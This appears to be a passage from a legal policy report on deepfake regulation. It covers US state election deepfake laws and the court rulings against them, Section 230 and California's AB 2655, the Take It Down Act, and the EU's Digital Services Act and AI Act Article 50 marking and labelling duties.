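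New Hampshire passed two deepfake laws that summer. Some other states' statutes would not have covered the call. Texas's applies only to video. Arizona's and Montana's protect only candidates who are on the ballot, and Biden was not on New Hampshire's, so supporters had to write in his name. Minnesota's would have covered the call because it includes sound recordings and applies once absentee voting starts, but a Minnesota prosecutor would have faced the same argument about what Kramer intended.

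### Free-speech rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana

Federal judges have ruled against three of these laws under the First Amendment. Their reasoning draws on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The Court refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it is false, though states can still punish fraud and defamation. Stewart and Littau (2026) find in *The Right to Lie with AI?* that the decision gives false political speech strong protection. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the state must have a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than that reason requires.

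California's AB 2839, signed in September 2024, banned deceptive election content that was digitally made or altered, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the day the governor signed it. He complained in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that any candidate, any election official and everyone who saw the videos could sue over them. California argued that such deepfakes are unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

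Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but he found the law far too broad and blocked it in October 2024. The final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), came in August 2025. Mendez wrote that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025). In the same litigation, he also struck down AB 2655, a companion law on platforms.

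The treatment of satire badly weakened California's case. AB 2839 exempted parody only if the maker labelled it as manipulated, in text as large as the largest other text on screen. On Kohls's video, that label would have filled the picture. Wiley's alert attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to missing exemptions for satire, which is not quite accurate for California. Colorado has the same rule on text size but does not require a label on satire.

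Hawaii's law applied for longer, from February of each election year to the general election. It covered people who spread unlabelled deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also challenged the California laws, sued, and a federal judge struck the law down in early 2026. Because the ban required only a risk of harm, a satirist could have broken it without deceiving any voters.

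The Montana case is more worrying for other states because Montana's law required only a label. The political committee Accountability in State Government had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The commissioner then said the complaints would be dismissed, but Judge Susan Watters held that this did not end the case. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the committee was planning more such ads for the general election and feared prosecution.

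On 16 September, Judge Watters found that Montana's deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech by viewpoint as well as by content. The law required labels on negative ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Its definition of a deepfake depends on an intent to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, so a fake that attacks an opponent violates the law much more clearly than one that flatters the sponsor.

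Requiring intent narrows a law, which courts want, but requiring an intent to injure also singles out criticism. Arizona's and Alabama's laws both require an intent to harm a candidate's reputation, so they look open to the same objection. Minnesota's and Texas's laws refer to injuring a candidate or influencing the result, so they also cover fakes that flatter a candidate. The Texas law has a different problem. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) describes how the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring subsection on misleading campaign messages. The deepfake offence uses the same phrase about intent as that subsection.

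Watters's order protects only the committee and Bartel. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court had limited the power of federal judges to block a law for people who are not part of the case. Every other Montana campaign therefore still had to label its deepfakes in the autumn of 2026, unless it brought its own suit. The order is preliminary, and the case continues.

California and Hawaii have responded with laws that don't single out election deepfakes. Axios reports that Hawaii has banned advertisements that use deepfakes of people without their consent, which protects a person's likeness rather than voters' judgement. California has relied on its AI Transparency Act, which puts duties on the maker of the tool. A new California bill on election deepfakes, AB 502, passed the Assembly in April 2025, but legislators shelved it in September, within weeks of Mendez's final ruling. Kohls's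 case did not cover AB 2355, a separate 2024 law that requires political committees to label AI ads.

### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Congress has set no national rule for election deepfakes, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models. A presentation by NCSL lists an exception for laws that make AI easier to deploy, and the House version also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) counted 64 new state deepfake laws that year up to 10 July, including eight on political communications and 42 on sexual deepfakes.

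In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on what judges decide or Congress later passes. Private speakers, not the federal government, brought the cases that defeated the California and Hawaii laws and limited Montana's.

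Both federal efforts would affect some ways of assigning responsibility more than others. The House ban would have left the criminal offences in Minnesota and Texas alone, and a state could have argued that a law about campaign ads regulates speakers, not AI models. But the ban was meant to stop states from requiring developers to build in safeguards. State legislators who expect another attempt therefore have a reason to keep placing responsibility on speakers, though laws that do so are the most vulnerable to First Amendment challenges.

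### What these laws give a developer reason to build

In the earlier example, a company would install a $1 million filter only if it had to pay for more than a third of the harm the filter prevented. Under these seven statutes, it pays for essentially none of that harm. A filter that refused to depict candidates would not reduce the company's damages or fines, and it would lose the company subscriptions from campaigns, which may lawfully run labelled fakes in most states that have a law.

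Campaigns have a reason to pay for help with labels, because the rules differ by state. Montana requires a video label to fill at least 4% of the picture's height and an audio label to last at least eight seconds. Colorado has its own wording and metadata rule, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Washington as another state that requires labels in metadata. A provider could sell a setting that produces the right label for each state and writes the metadata automatically, and a signed C2PA manifest could hold everything Colorado requires. This would help customers who mean to comply, but the person who faked the withdrawal would switch it off or use a tool without it.

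Usage logs would be more useful against that person. A candidate who sues in Colorado or Montana must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and the provider's record of who typed the prompt could be decisive. None of the seven statutes requires a provider to keep such a record. Storing logs and answering subpoenas costs money, so a provider considering only these laws might prefer to keep no logs.

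Developers still face bad publicity, which was enough to make ElevenLabs close an account but hasn't produced dependable safeguards across the industry. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports significant flaws in popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. The tests can't show how much of this is due to the law, since recognising synthetic media is also technically hard. But they do show that, with 29 state laws in effect, a voter who asked a chatbot whether a clip it had made was real would often have got no useful answer.

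## Platforms in the United States and the EU: duties to remove or label, and immunity

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act would probably protect platforms that carry deepfakes even if state election laws did not exempt them. California tested this protection with a 2024 law that required large platforms to remove or label election fakes, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2025. Congress has imposed a removal duty only for intimate images. The EU requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

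### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a letter that a newspaper printed can sue the newspaper, but a person defamed in a social network post can normally sue only the user who wrote it. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*, by X's lawyers Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026), sets out the test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A defendant is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and the information came from someone else.

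The Ninth Circuit treats reviewing posts, editing them and deciding whether to take them down as publishing. If X ignored ten complaints about the fake withdrawal video, the candidate could not normally recover damages from X for leaving it up. Congress wanted services to moderate content without fearing that doing so would make them liable. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, though it does not limit federal criminal law.

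A platform can still be liable for failing a duty that doesn't require it to change what it publishes. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected X from most claims by people who appeared in child sexual abuse material on the service, but let them pursue a claim that X failed to report the material promptly to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* (2025).

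The shield may not cover content that a platform generates itself. It applies only to information from another provider, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A platform whose own image generator produced a fake had a part in creating it, unlike a platform that only carries the withdrawal clip. The company could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea and that the software only followed instructions, but this defence seems weak when the software produced the whole picture, since partial responsibility is enough. Even without the shield, the candidate would need a law to sue under, and state election laws rarely cover toolmakers.

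Much of immunity's value to platforms is that it can end a lawsuit early. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a Ninth Circuit panel held in August that a platform can't appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services will have to fight long and costly suits before they can rely on immunity. The ruling gives platforms somewhat more reason to avoid being sued, including by removing lawful posts.

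### California's AB 2655, from report to lawsuit

AB 2655 applied to social media platforms, search engines, advertising networks and other large services with at least a million California users in the previous year. Suppose the clip of the candidate for governor appeared on one of them a week before the election.

When a California resident reports a clip through the reporting tool that the platform must provide, the platform has 36 hours to reply and explain what it has done. The duty to remove the clip applies only if it is "materially deceptive content", which means digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The clip must also show a candidate saying something they never said, in a way that is reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances of election. Finally, the platform must know that the clip meets these conditions or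 recklessly disregard the fact. If the duty applies, the platform must take the clip down within 72 hours of the report and remove any copies it later discovers.

The withdrawal clip would easily meet these conditions once the platform confirmed that the candidate was still running. A similar fake of a school board candidate would not, because the law defined candidates as people running for federal or state office. The law also covered fakes of election officials and elected officials if the fakes were likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. That provision would have helped against some of the fake evidence of fraud that election officials now fear.

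The removal duty began 120 days before an election and, for some content, continued until 60 days after it. For fakes outside that period, and for some in advertisements, the platform only had to add a label. The labelling duty began six months before the election. The law exempted satire but did not define it.

A candidate or official who had reported a fake could sue if the platform missed a deadline or if they disagreed with its decision. The state's Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. Plaintiffs could ask a court to order the platform to comply, but not to award damages. Nobody could sue under the law over a wrongful removal. Taking down a post costs a platform far less than defending a lawsuit, so a platform that was unsure about a clip would usually remove it. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, raised this risk of over-removal in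 its brief to the Ninth Circuit.

The scale of the task matters less than X suggests. X says it carries about 170 billion posts a year and received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, about 1.2 million a day, but those figures cover every country and every kind of complaint. The trial judge found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, though X's breakdown of that number includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law classed as election officials. A platform could compile a list of a few hundred candidates in an afternoon.

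Deciding what a candidate really said or meant is harder. X's lawyers cite a five-second clip that Kamala Harris's campaign account posted in August 2024. In it, JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, seems to concede that Republicans are anti-union, because the clip ends just before he says "but not me and not Donald Trump". The footage is genuine, so neither a mark nor an AI detector would help a moderator judge it.

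### The August 2025 ruling and the appeal

Judge Mendez ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. He struck down AB 2839 the same month. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is a publisher's decision, and that adding a label resembles editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting duty existed only to support removal and labelling, so Section 230 overrides it too. Mendez also relied on a separate clause of Section 230 that protects services offering users technical means to restrict objectionable material. California's Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted a challenge under Section 230 before the law passed.

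The judgment of 20 August, quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, permanently bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble. California then agreed with the other challengers not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects, so it now applies to almost no one in practice. Mendez did not decide whether the law also violates the First Amendment.

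In January 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655 (appeal No. 25-6138), as MediaPost's *California To Court* reports. According to X's lawyers, the state accepts that X is an online service and that the posts come from its users, and disputes only whether the law treats platforms as publishers.

California mainly argues that publishers make choices, while AB 2655 leaves a platform no choice about a reported fake that meets the definition. X answers that the platform must still judge whether a clip meets the definition, and that Section 230 was meant to prevent laws from taking the choice away from platforms. X's argument seems stronger. Any law ordering removal leaves the platform without a choice, so California's reasoning would exempt from Section 230 the laws that interfere most with publishing.

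California also argues that AB 2655 does not require platforms to monitor posts, because the duty begins with a report. X responds that the law required platforms to find copies of fakes they had already removed, and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to removal decisions as well as to monitoring. Finally, California argues that a platform would be liable for breaking a statute rather than for publishing. But every claim under a statute can be described that way, and the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to several, including claims under federal child pornography statutes.

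Bursch and Scruggs (2026), in *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee*, ask the court to uphold the ruling on First Amendment grounds too. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* quotes their complaint that California never proved that the targeted content had "deceived a single voter". The choice of grounds matters because Congress could amend Section 230 to let states pass laws like AB 2655, but it could not override a First Amendment ruling by statute.

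The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The *Kohls v. Bonta* case page kept by Kohls's lawyers lists the answering briefs of 11 March 2026 as the latest filing. California therefore held its November election without the law.

### X's lawsuit in Minnesota

X sued in 2025 to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law under both Section 230 and the Constitution. In July, the court paused the constitutional claims pending an appeal in a related case brought by Kohls, and let the Section 230 claim go ahead (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025).

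On 2 December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim for lack of standing. X had not shown the actual or threatened harm from the law that standing requires, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that the ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim. The ruling also did not settle whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law.

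After X amended its complaint, Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss it. He argued that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The difference from California probably lies in how each state wrote its law. AB 2655 gave platforms specific tasks and deadlines, so X could easily show that the law affected it. Minnesota's law is hard for X to challenge, partly because it requires so little of X. The offence depends on intent, and a complaint from the candidate might make X aware that the withdrawal clip was false, but it would not show that X wanted to change the election result.

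### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that provide a forum for user content to give people a clear way to request removal, and to remove the image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty for breaking these removal rules at $53,088 per violation.

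Section 230 is a much smaller obstacle to the Take It Down Act than to state laws. It overrides inconsistent state law, but a court would probably let a later, more specific federal law prevail over it. Moderators also have an easier decision than with election fakes, which raise questions of truth and satire that the candidate's word can't settle. They need to know whether the image is intimate and whether the person shown, who usually makes the request, agreed to its publication. Because the act covers real and fake images alike, they don't have to find out whether AI made the picture or whether the event happened. Platforms still have a reason to remove too much, since they risk a $53,088 penalty by leaving an image up and very little by taking down a lawful one.

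The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote to major platforms on 11 May and opened a complaints website. According to the National Law Review, it has advised companies to use hashing to block later uploads of an image they have removed. Hashing does not block a new fake of the same person.

Axios reports that advocates complain of inconsistent removal processes and expect strong enforcement to require litigation. The FTC announced in May that it was investigating violations, but does not seem to have brought a public case against a platform by early December. Less than seven months of enforcement is too short a time to show whether the penalty works.

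### The EU's risk duties for very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects platforms from liability less than Section 230 does. A service that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. The rule covers only illegal content, and a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from a race may be lawful in some countries. In those countries, a platform need not remove the video when the candidate complains.

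Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, which also cover lawful content. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks and lists possible measures, such as marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag synthetic content. Platforms can choose other measures if they are reasonable and effective, so an election candidate can't demand a label on a particular clip. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

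In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for transparency breaches rather than deepfakes. The breaches included X's paid blue checkmarks, which exposed users to impersonation scams (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok, X's AI chatbot. Reports had found that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the central question as whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. This makes the safeguards in a generating tool part of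 a platform's legal duties. Under AB 2655, by contrast, a platform's duties began only after a fake was online.

However, the process is slow. The Commission opened an investigation into the risks of X's recommender systems in December 2023, and in January 2026 it extended the investigation instead of finishing it. The DSA can make a platform prepare for the next election, but it does little to help a candidate while a fake announcement of their withdrawal is spreading.

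### Whose safeguards a platform duty pays for

A removal duty gives a platform reason to hire reviewers, build a reporting tool and find copies of removed clips, but it gives company B, which made the withdrawal clip with company A's model, almost no reason to act. The platform has no contract with B that would let it recover its costs, and it may not know that B's tool made the clip.

Providers' marks help a platform comply only with laws that depend on whether AI made the content. AB 2655 depended on whether the content was deceptive, which a mark can't show. Marks do have a use where platforms must check for them, as in China and, from 2027, in California. Mendez's view that labelling resembles editing could make the California duty harder to defend if platforms challenge it under Section 230.

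A company that owns both the tool and the platform has more reason to put a filter in the tool, because the filter reduces its removal work. Suppose that handling one request under the Take It Down Act costs $50. A $1 million filter would pay for itself if it prevented 20,000 requests a year. If the platform often missed the 48-hour deadline, the filter would pay for itself by preventing 19 violations at $53,088 each. The act still gives the company no reason to prevent fakes that its users post on other companies' platforms. The company may also earn money from the attention that fakes attract.

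Owning both the AI tool and the platform can also make a company reluctant to check its own records. X could learn that a video was fake by comparing the Grok prompt with the post that followed. Under a law like AB 2655, which required knowledge or recklessness, that comparison would be strong evidence against X. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore keep the tool's logs from its moderators, even though the logs could help them find fakes quickly. The DSA gives companies less reason to do this because it requires platforms to look for risks.

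X introduced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images after an international outcry, around the time the Commission opened its case. The timing doesn't show how much the DSA contributed, because bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits also put pressure on X. Minnesota has since banned undressing tools outright. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that a federal court refused in September 2026 to block the ban for xAI, Grok's developer.

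People who say that Grok made sexual images of them are also suing xAI in California and Arkansas. In the Minnesota case, the state Attorney General's Office told the court that more than half a billion dollars had been set aside for potential losses in these and other claims. A reserve that large suggests that Section 230 is not certain to defeat the lawsuits. A candidate whose withdrawal announcement is faked has a weaker position than these plaintiffs, because that kind of fake breaks fewer laws than a fake nude does.

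## The EU AI Act: the provider marks, the deployer labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI tool to mark what the tool produces. It also requires a deployer who makes a deepfake with the tool to tell viewers that it is artificial.

The marking duty is in paragraph 2 of Article 50 and the labelling duty is in paragraph 4. The article's two other duties, on chatbots and on systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data, do not concern synthetic media. The European Commission explained the marking and labelling duties in its guidelines of 20 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but regulators will probably start from the guidelines.

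### Paragraph 2: marks and a way to read them

Paragraph 2 covers every provider whose system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text. The provider must mark the output in a form that software can read and make sure that people can detect it as artificial. In the Commission's view, a company that embeds a watermark but offers no way to check for it breaks the rule. The marks and the detector together must meet four requirements:

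- effectiveness: people can use them to tell the tool's output from other content;
- reliability: they identify the output accurately in normal conditions;
- robustness: they still do so after alterations, including deliberate attacks;
- interoperability: they work across different companies' systems.

Providers must meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a start-up can't argue that a standard watermark is infeasible because its own engineers can't implement it.

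A provider need not mark output if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. Removing red-eye, blurring a face, colouring a black-and-white film and translating a text are all exempt, but replacing a face or synthesising speech in a particular person's voice is not. If a campaign dubs its candidate into Spanish with a cloned voice, for example, the file it receives should be marked, but a translation of the speech's text need not be. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

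The Act therefore allows but doesn't require a mark after the kind of trivial edit that Young and colleagues warned could discredit a genuine photograph. A provider may find it simpler to mark everything.

Paragraph 5 of the article requires information to reach people clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. For marks, the Commission takes this to mean when someone checking a file opens the detection tool. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply fully while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. This is a fair description of paragraph 2 by itself, but paragraph 4 is meant to inform people who haven't thought to check.

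### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. Text can't be a deepfake under this definition. The resemblance must be close but need not be exact. The Commission interprets "entities" to mean animals and other living things.

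The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include subjects that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented nurse complaining about an invented hospital can be a deepfake. A video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't, because nobody would believe it. The reason for the broad reading is that an invented witness can mislead people as well as a real one. But it stretches the word a long way, and a company facing a fine over an invented person would have a reasonable argument against the fine in court.

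The EU definition also covers fakes of places and events, including a fake video of ballot counting in which nobody is recognisable. The US election laws may not cover such a video.

The deployer's intention doesn't affect whether a clip counts as a deepfake, but the audience does. By the Commission's standard, a clip that wouldn't fool an average viewer can still be a deepfake if it would fool children, elderly people or others with little experience of AI who will foreseeably see it. The setting can also weigh against requiring a label, since cinema audiences, for example, don't expect the scenery behind an actor to be real.

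The Commission's examples go well beyond politics and include a cloned podcast presenter, a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff, and an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is. A picture of a real car against an AI-generated background needs no label if it doesn't mislead viewers about the car.

### Who has to label

Paragraph 4 requires the deployer to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, in a way that people can notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

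The deployer is whoever decides to use the system and how to use it, so an animator's employer is the deployer, not the animator. If a client commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to the agency, the agency is the deployer. A political party could therefore hire an agency, let it choose its own tools, and not be responsible under Article 50 if the agency forgot the label. Montana's law, by contrast, covers whoever pays for or sponsors the fake.

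Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The exemption does not cover anyone who regularly makes money from the activity or acts on behalf of a professional deployer. A campaign's duty to label the fake withdrawal video would therefore cover a volunteer who made it on the campaign's instructions.

Within those limits the Commission reads the exemption broadly, so a supporter who acted alone in faking the withdrawal would have no duty to label the clip, even if a million people saw it on social media. A court might read the exemption more narrowly. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a similar exemption for personal activities did not cover publishing information to everyone on the internet. An attempt to change an election result is also hard to describe as purely personal.

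The personal-use exemption applies only to the user, so the provider must still mark the file. The Commission gives the example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes, which needs a mark but no label.

Platforms, hosting services and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. A platform becomes a provider if it offers its own generator, and a deployer if it uses AI for its own marketing. Platforms can also give users a labelling button, which deployers may rely on for posts on that service. The Digital Services Act's risk duties for the largest platforms apply separately.

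The Commission also wants deployers to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms with the companies that distribute their work, so that the label is still visible when the audience first sees the content. This is the closest Article 50 comes to reaching distributors, and only through their contracts with deployers.

### Satire, art and edited text

The deployer of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, the disclosure could appear in a film's credits or beside a satirical video. The rule is milder than California's AB 2839 but stricter than Colorado's exemption for satire.

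The word "evidently" limits this lighter rule. Viewers must be able to recognise the work as satire or fiction from its style, its setting or what they expect of it. The Commission says a clip that mixes information with entertainment counts as informative and needs the ordinary label. A parody that many viewers took for news would therefore need the ordinary label too, and satirists are most likely to disagree with a regulator over such cases.

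Paragraph 4 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. A deployer need not label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. The exception no longer applies if the publisher lets an AI system substantially change the text after approval.

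This exception covers only text. A newspaper must still label an AI-generated video reconstruction that meets the definition of a deepfake, even if an editor has checked every detail. The difference makes some sense, because readers of an article mainly rely on whoever is responsible for it, while viewers of a realistic video may think they are seeing the event itself.

### Open-source systems and borrowed marks

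The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 50. A developer who gives away a video face-swapping app must make sure it marks its output, just as a company that charges for one must.

The Commission distinguishes an AI system, which people can use, from components such as a model that others build into a system. Article 50 doesn't apply to someone who publishes only a component, so a developer can put a video model's weights online without building in marking and leave that duty to whoever builds an app on it. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Commission says marking may form part of the developer's separate duty to reduce systemic risks.

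The same distinction protects company A in the withdrawal example if it only trains the model. Company B, which offers the app, is the provider and must mark the clip. It can add the mark to the finished video, rely on a mark that A's model or software inserts, or use a specialist's service. B may also rely on A's test results, but it must be able to show the regulator that the marks work and that people can detect them. B, not A, faces the fine if A's watermark disappears whenever somebody compresses a video.

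If a company alters an existing system, for example by training it on new data, and offers the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of the new system and can't leave responsibility with the original company.

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from December 2025, gave model developers a larger role than the final version does. It recommended layers of marking for developers of general-purpose models as well as for system providers, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The second draft, from March 2026, eased the obligations on model providers (headline of Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*). WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that specialises in video, urged the drafters not to remove a measure on marking built into open-weight models. The final version only encourages model developers to build in marks.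 The drafters had a legal reason, since Article 50 names providers of systems and a voluntary code can't extend the Act. But the marking duty is weakest for open-weight models, which WITNESS wanted the code to cover.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks that work but doesn't specify any technique. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 fills in the details. Six independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, with more than 180 participants. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that no single technique can currently meet all four requirements for most content, so providers who sign the Code must normally use two:

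- **Signed metadata.** The file records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that fits this description, although the Code doesn't name it.
- **An imperceptible watermark** in the content itself.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs neither. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already set out how it will mark text from its Claude models.

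The watermark must withstand compression, cropping, screenshots and filming of the screen, as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. The Code does not specify how well a watermark must perform. Until regulators recognise a common benchmark, each provider tests against its own, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a watermark is good enough.

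The signature is also weaker in software that runs on the user's own computer. Such an app may have to contain its secret signing key, and someone who extracted the key could sign false statements in the provider's name. The Code requires providers to protect their keys except where local use doesn't permit it.

Each provider must offer a free detection tool that covers every type of mark it uses, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but may not charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. Users must be able to download a signed record of the result. A candidate could use this record to show a newsroom within hours that a clip was synthetic. The tool must delete the uploaded file after the check.

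The Code also tries to help the voter who doesn't know which company's detector to use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way of connecting their detectors. They could agree on a standard method for sending a file to the right detector, run a shared detector, or put a public "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use. If this works, one search could cover the main companies' output, though it won't cover tools whose providers haven't joined or don't mark their output at all.

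Signatories must keep existing metadata when a user uploads a marked file, as far as feasible. They must forbid users from deliberately removing it, and they must not offer tools for defeating marks. Open-source developers need only mention in their documentation that users should leave the metadata in place.

The Code provides deployers with EU icons built around the letters "AI". One adds "generated" and another "modified", because user tests in several countries found that people understood icons with words better. The deployer must place the icon on the content, for instance in the top right corner. A video needs it at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that a short clip may still include it. An audio deepfake needs a spoken disclaimer at the start or, for now, another audible signal that the deployer has explained to the public.

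### What signing the Code changes

The Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, agreed the next day. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the dates. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can expect regulators to focus on whether it follows the Code, and they may consider its efforts when setting a fine. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

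A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it meets the law. The Commission recommends that it compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the Code adds no obligations beyond the Act. That is formally true, and the Code lets a provider use a single technique if it can prove that this performs as well as two. In practice, though, the Code is likely to become the standard for everyone. The law firm Gleiss Lutz advises even companies that don't sign to match it.

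By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, Amazon or ElevenLabs, whose software produced the New Hampshire robocall. Those companies still have to obey Article 50 if they offer generative tools in the EU, and some may mark their output well without signing.

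The deployers, a less obvious group for protecting elections, include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, advertising agencies and several Greek news sites, but apparently no political party.

### Dates, regulators and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the EU market until 2 December to mark their output and make it detectable. Deployers got no extra time and had to label new deepfakes from August. The Act's ban on undressing tools also took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

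For four months, a deployer could therefore break the law by not labelling a video that the tool's provider did not yet have to mark. This applied to most popular tools, because they were on the market before August. Nobody has to mark or label deepfakes made before 2 August, so an old one that resurfaces during an election may lawfully have neither a mark nor a label.

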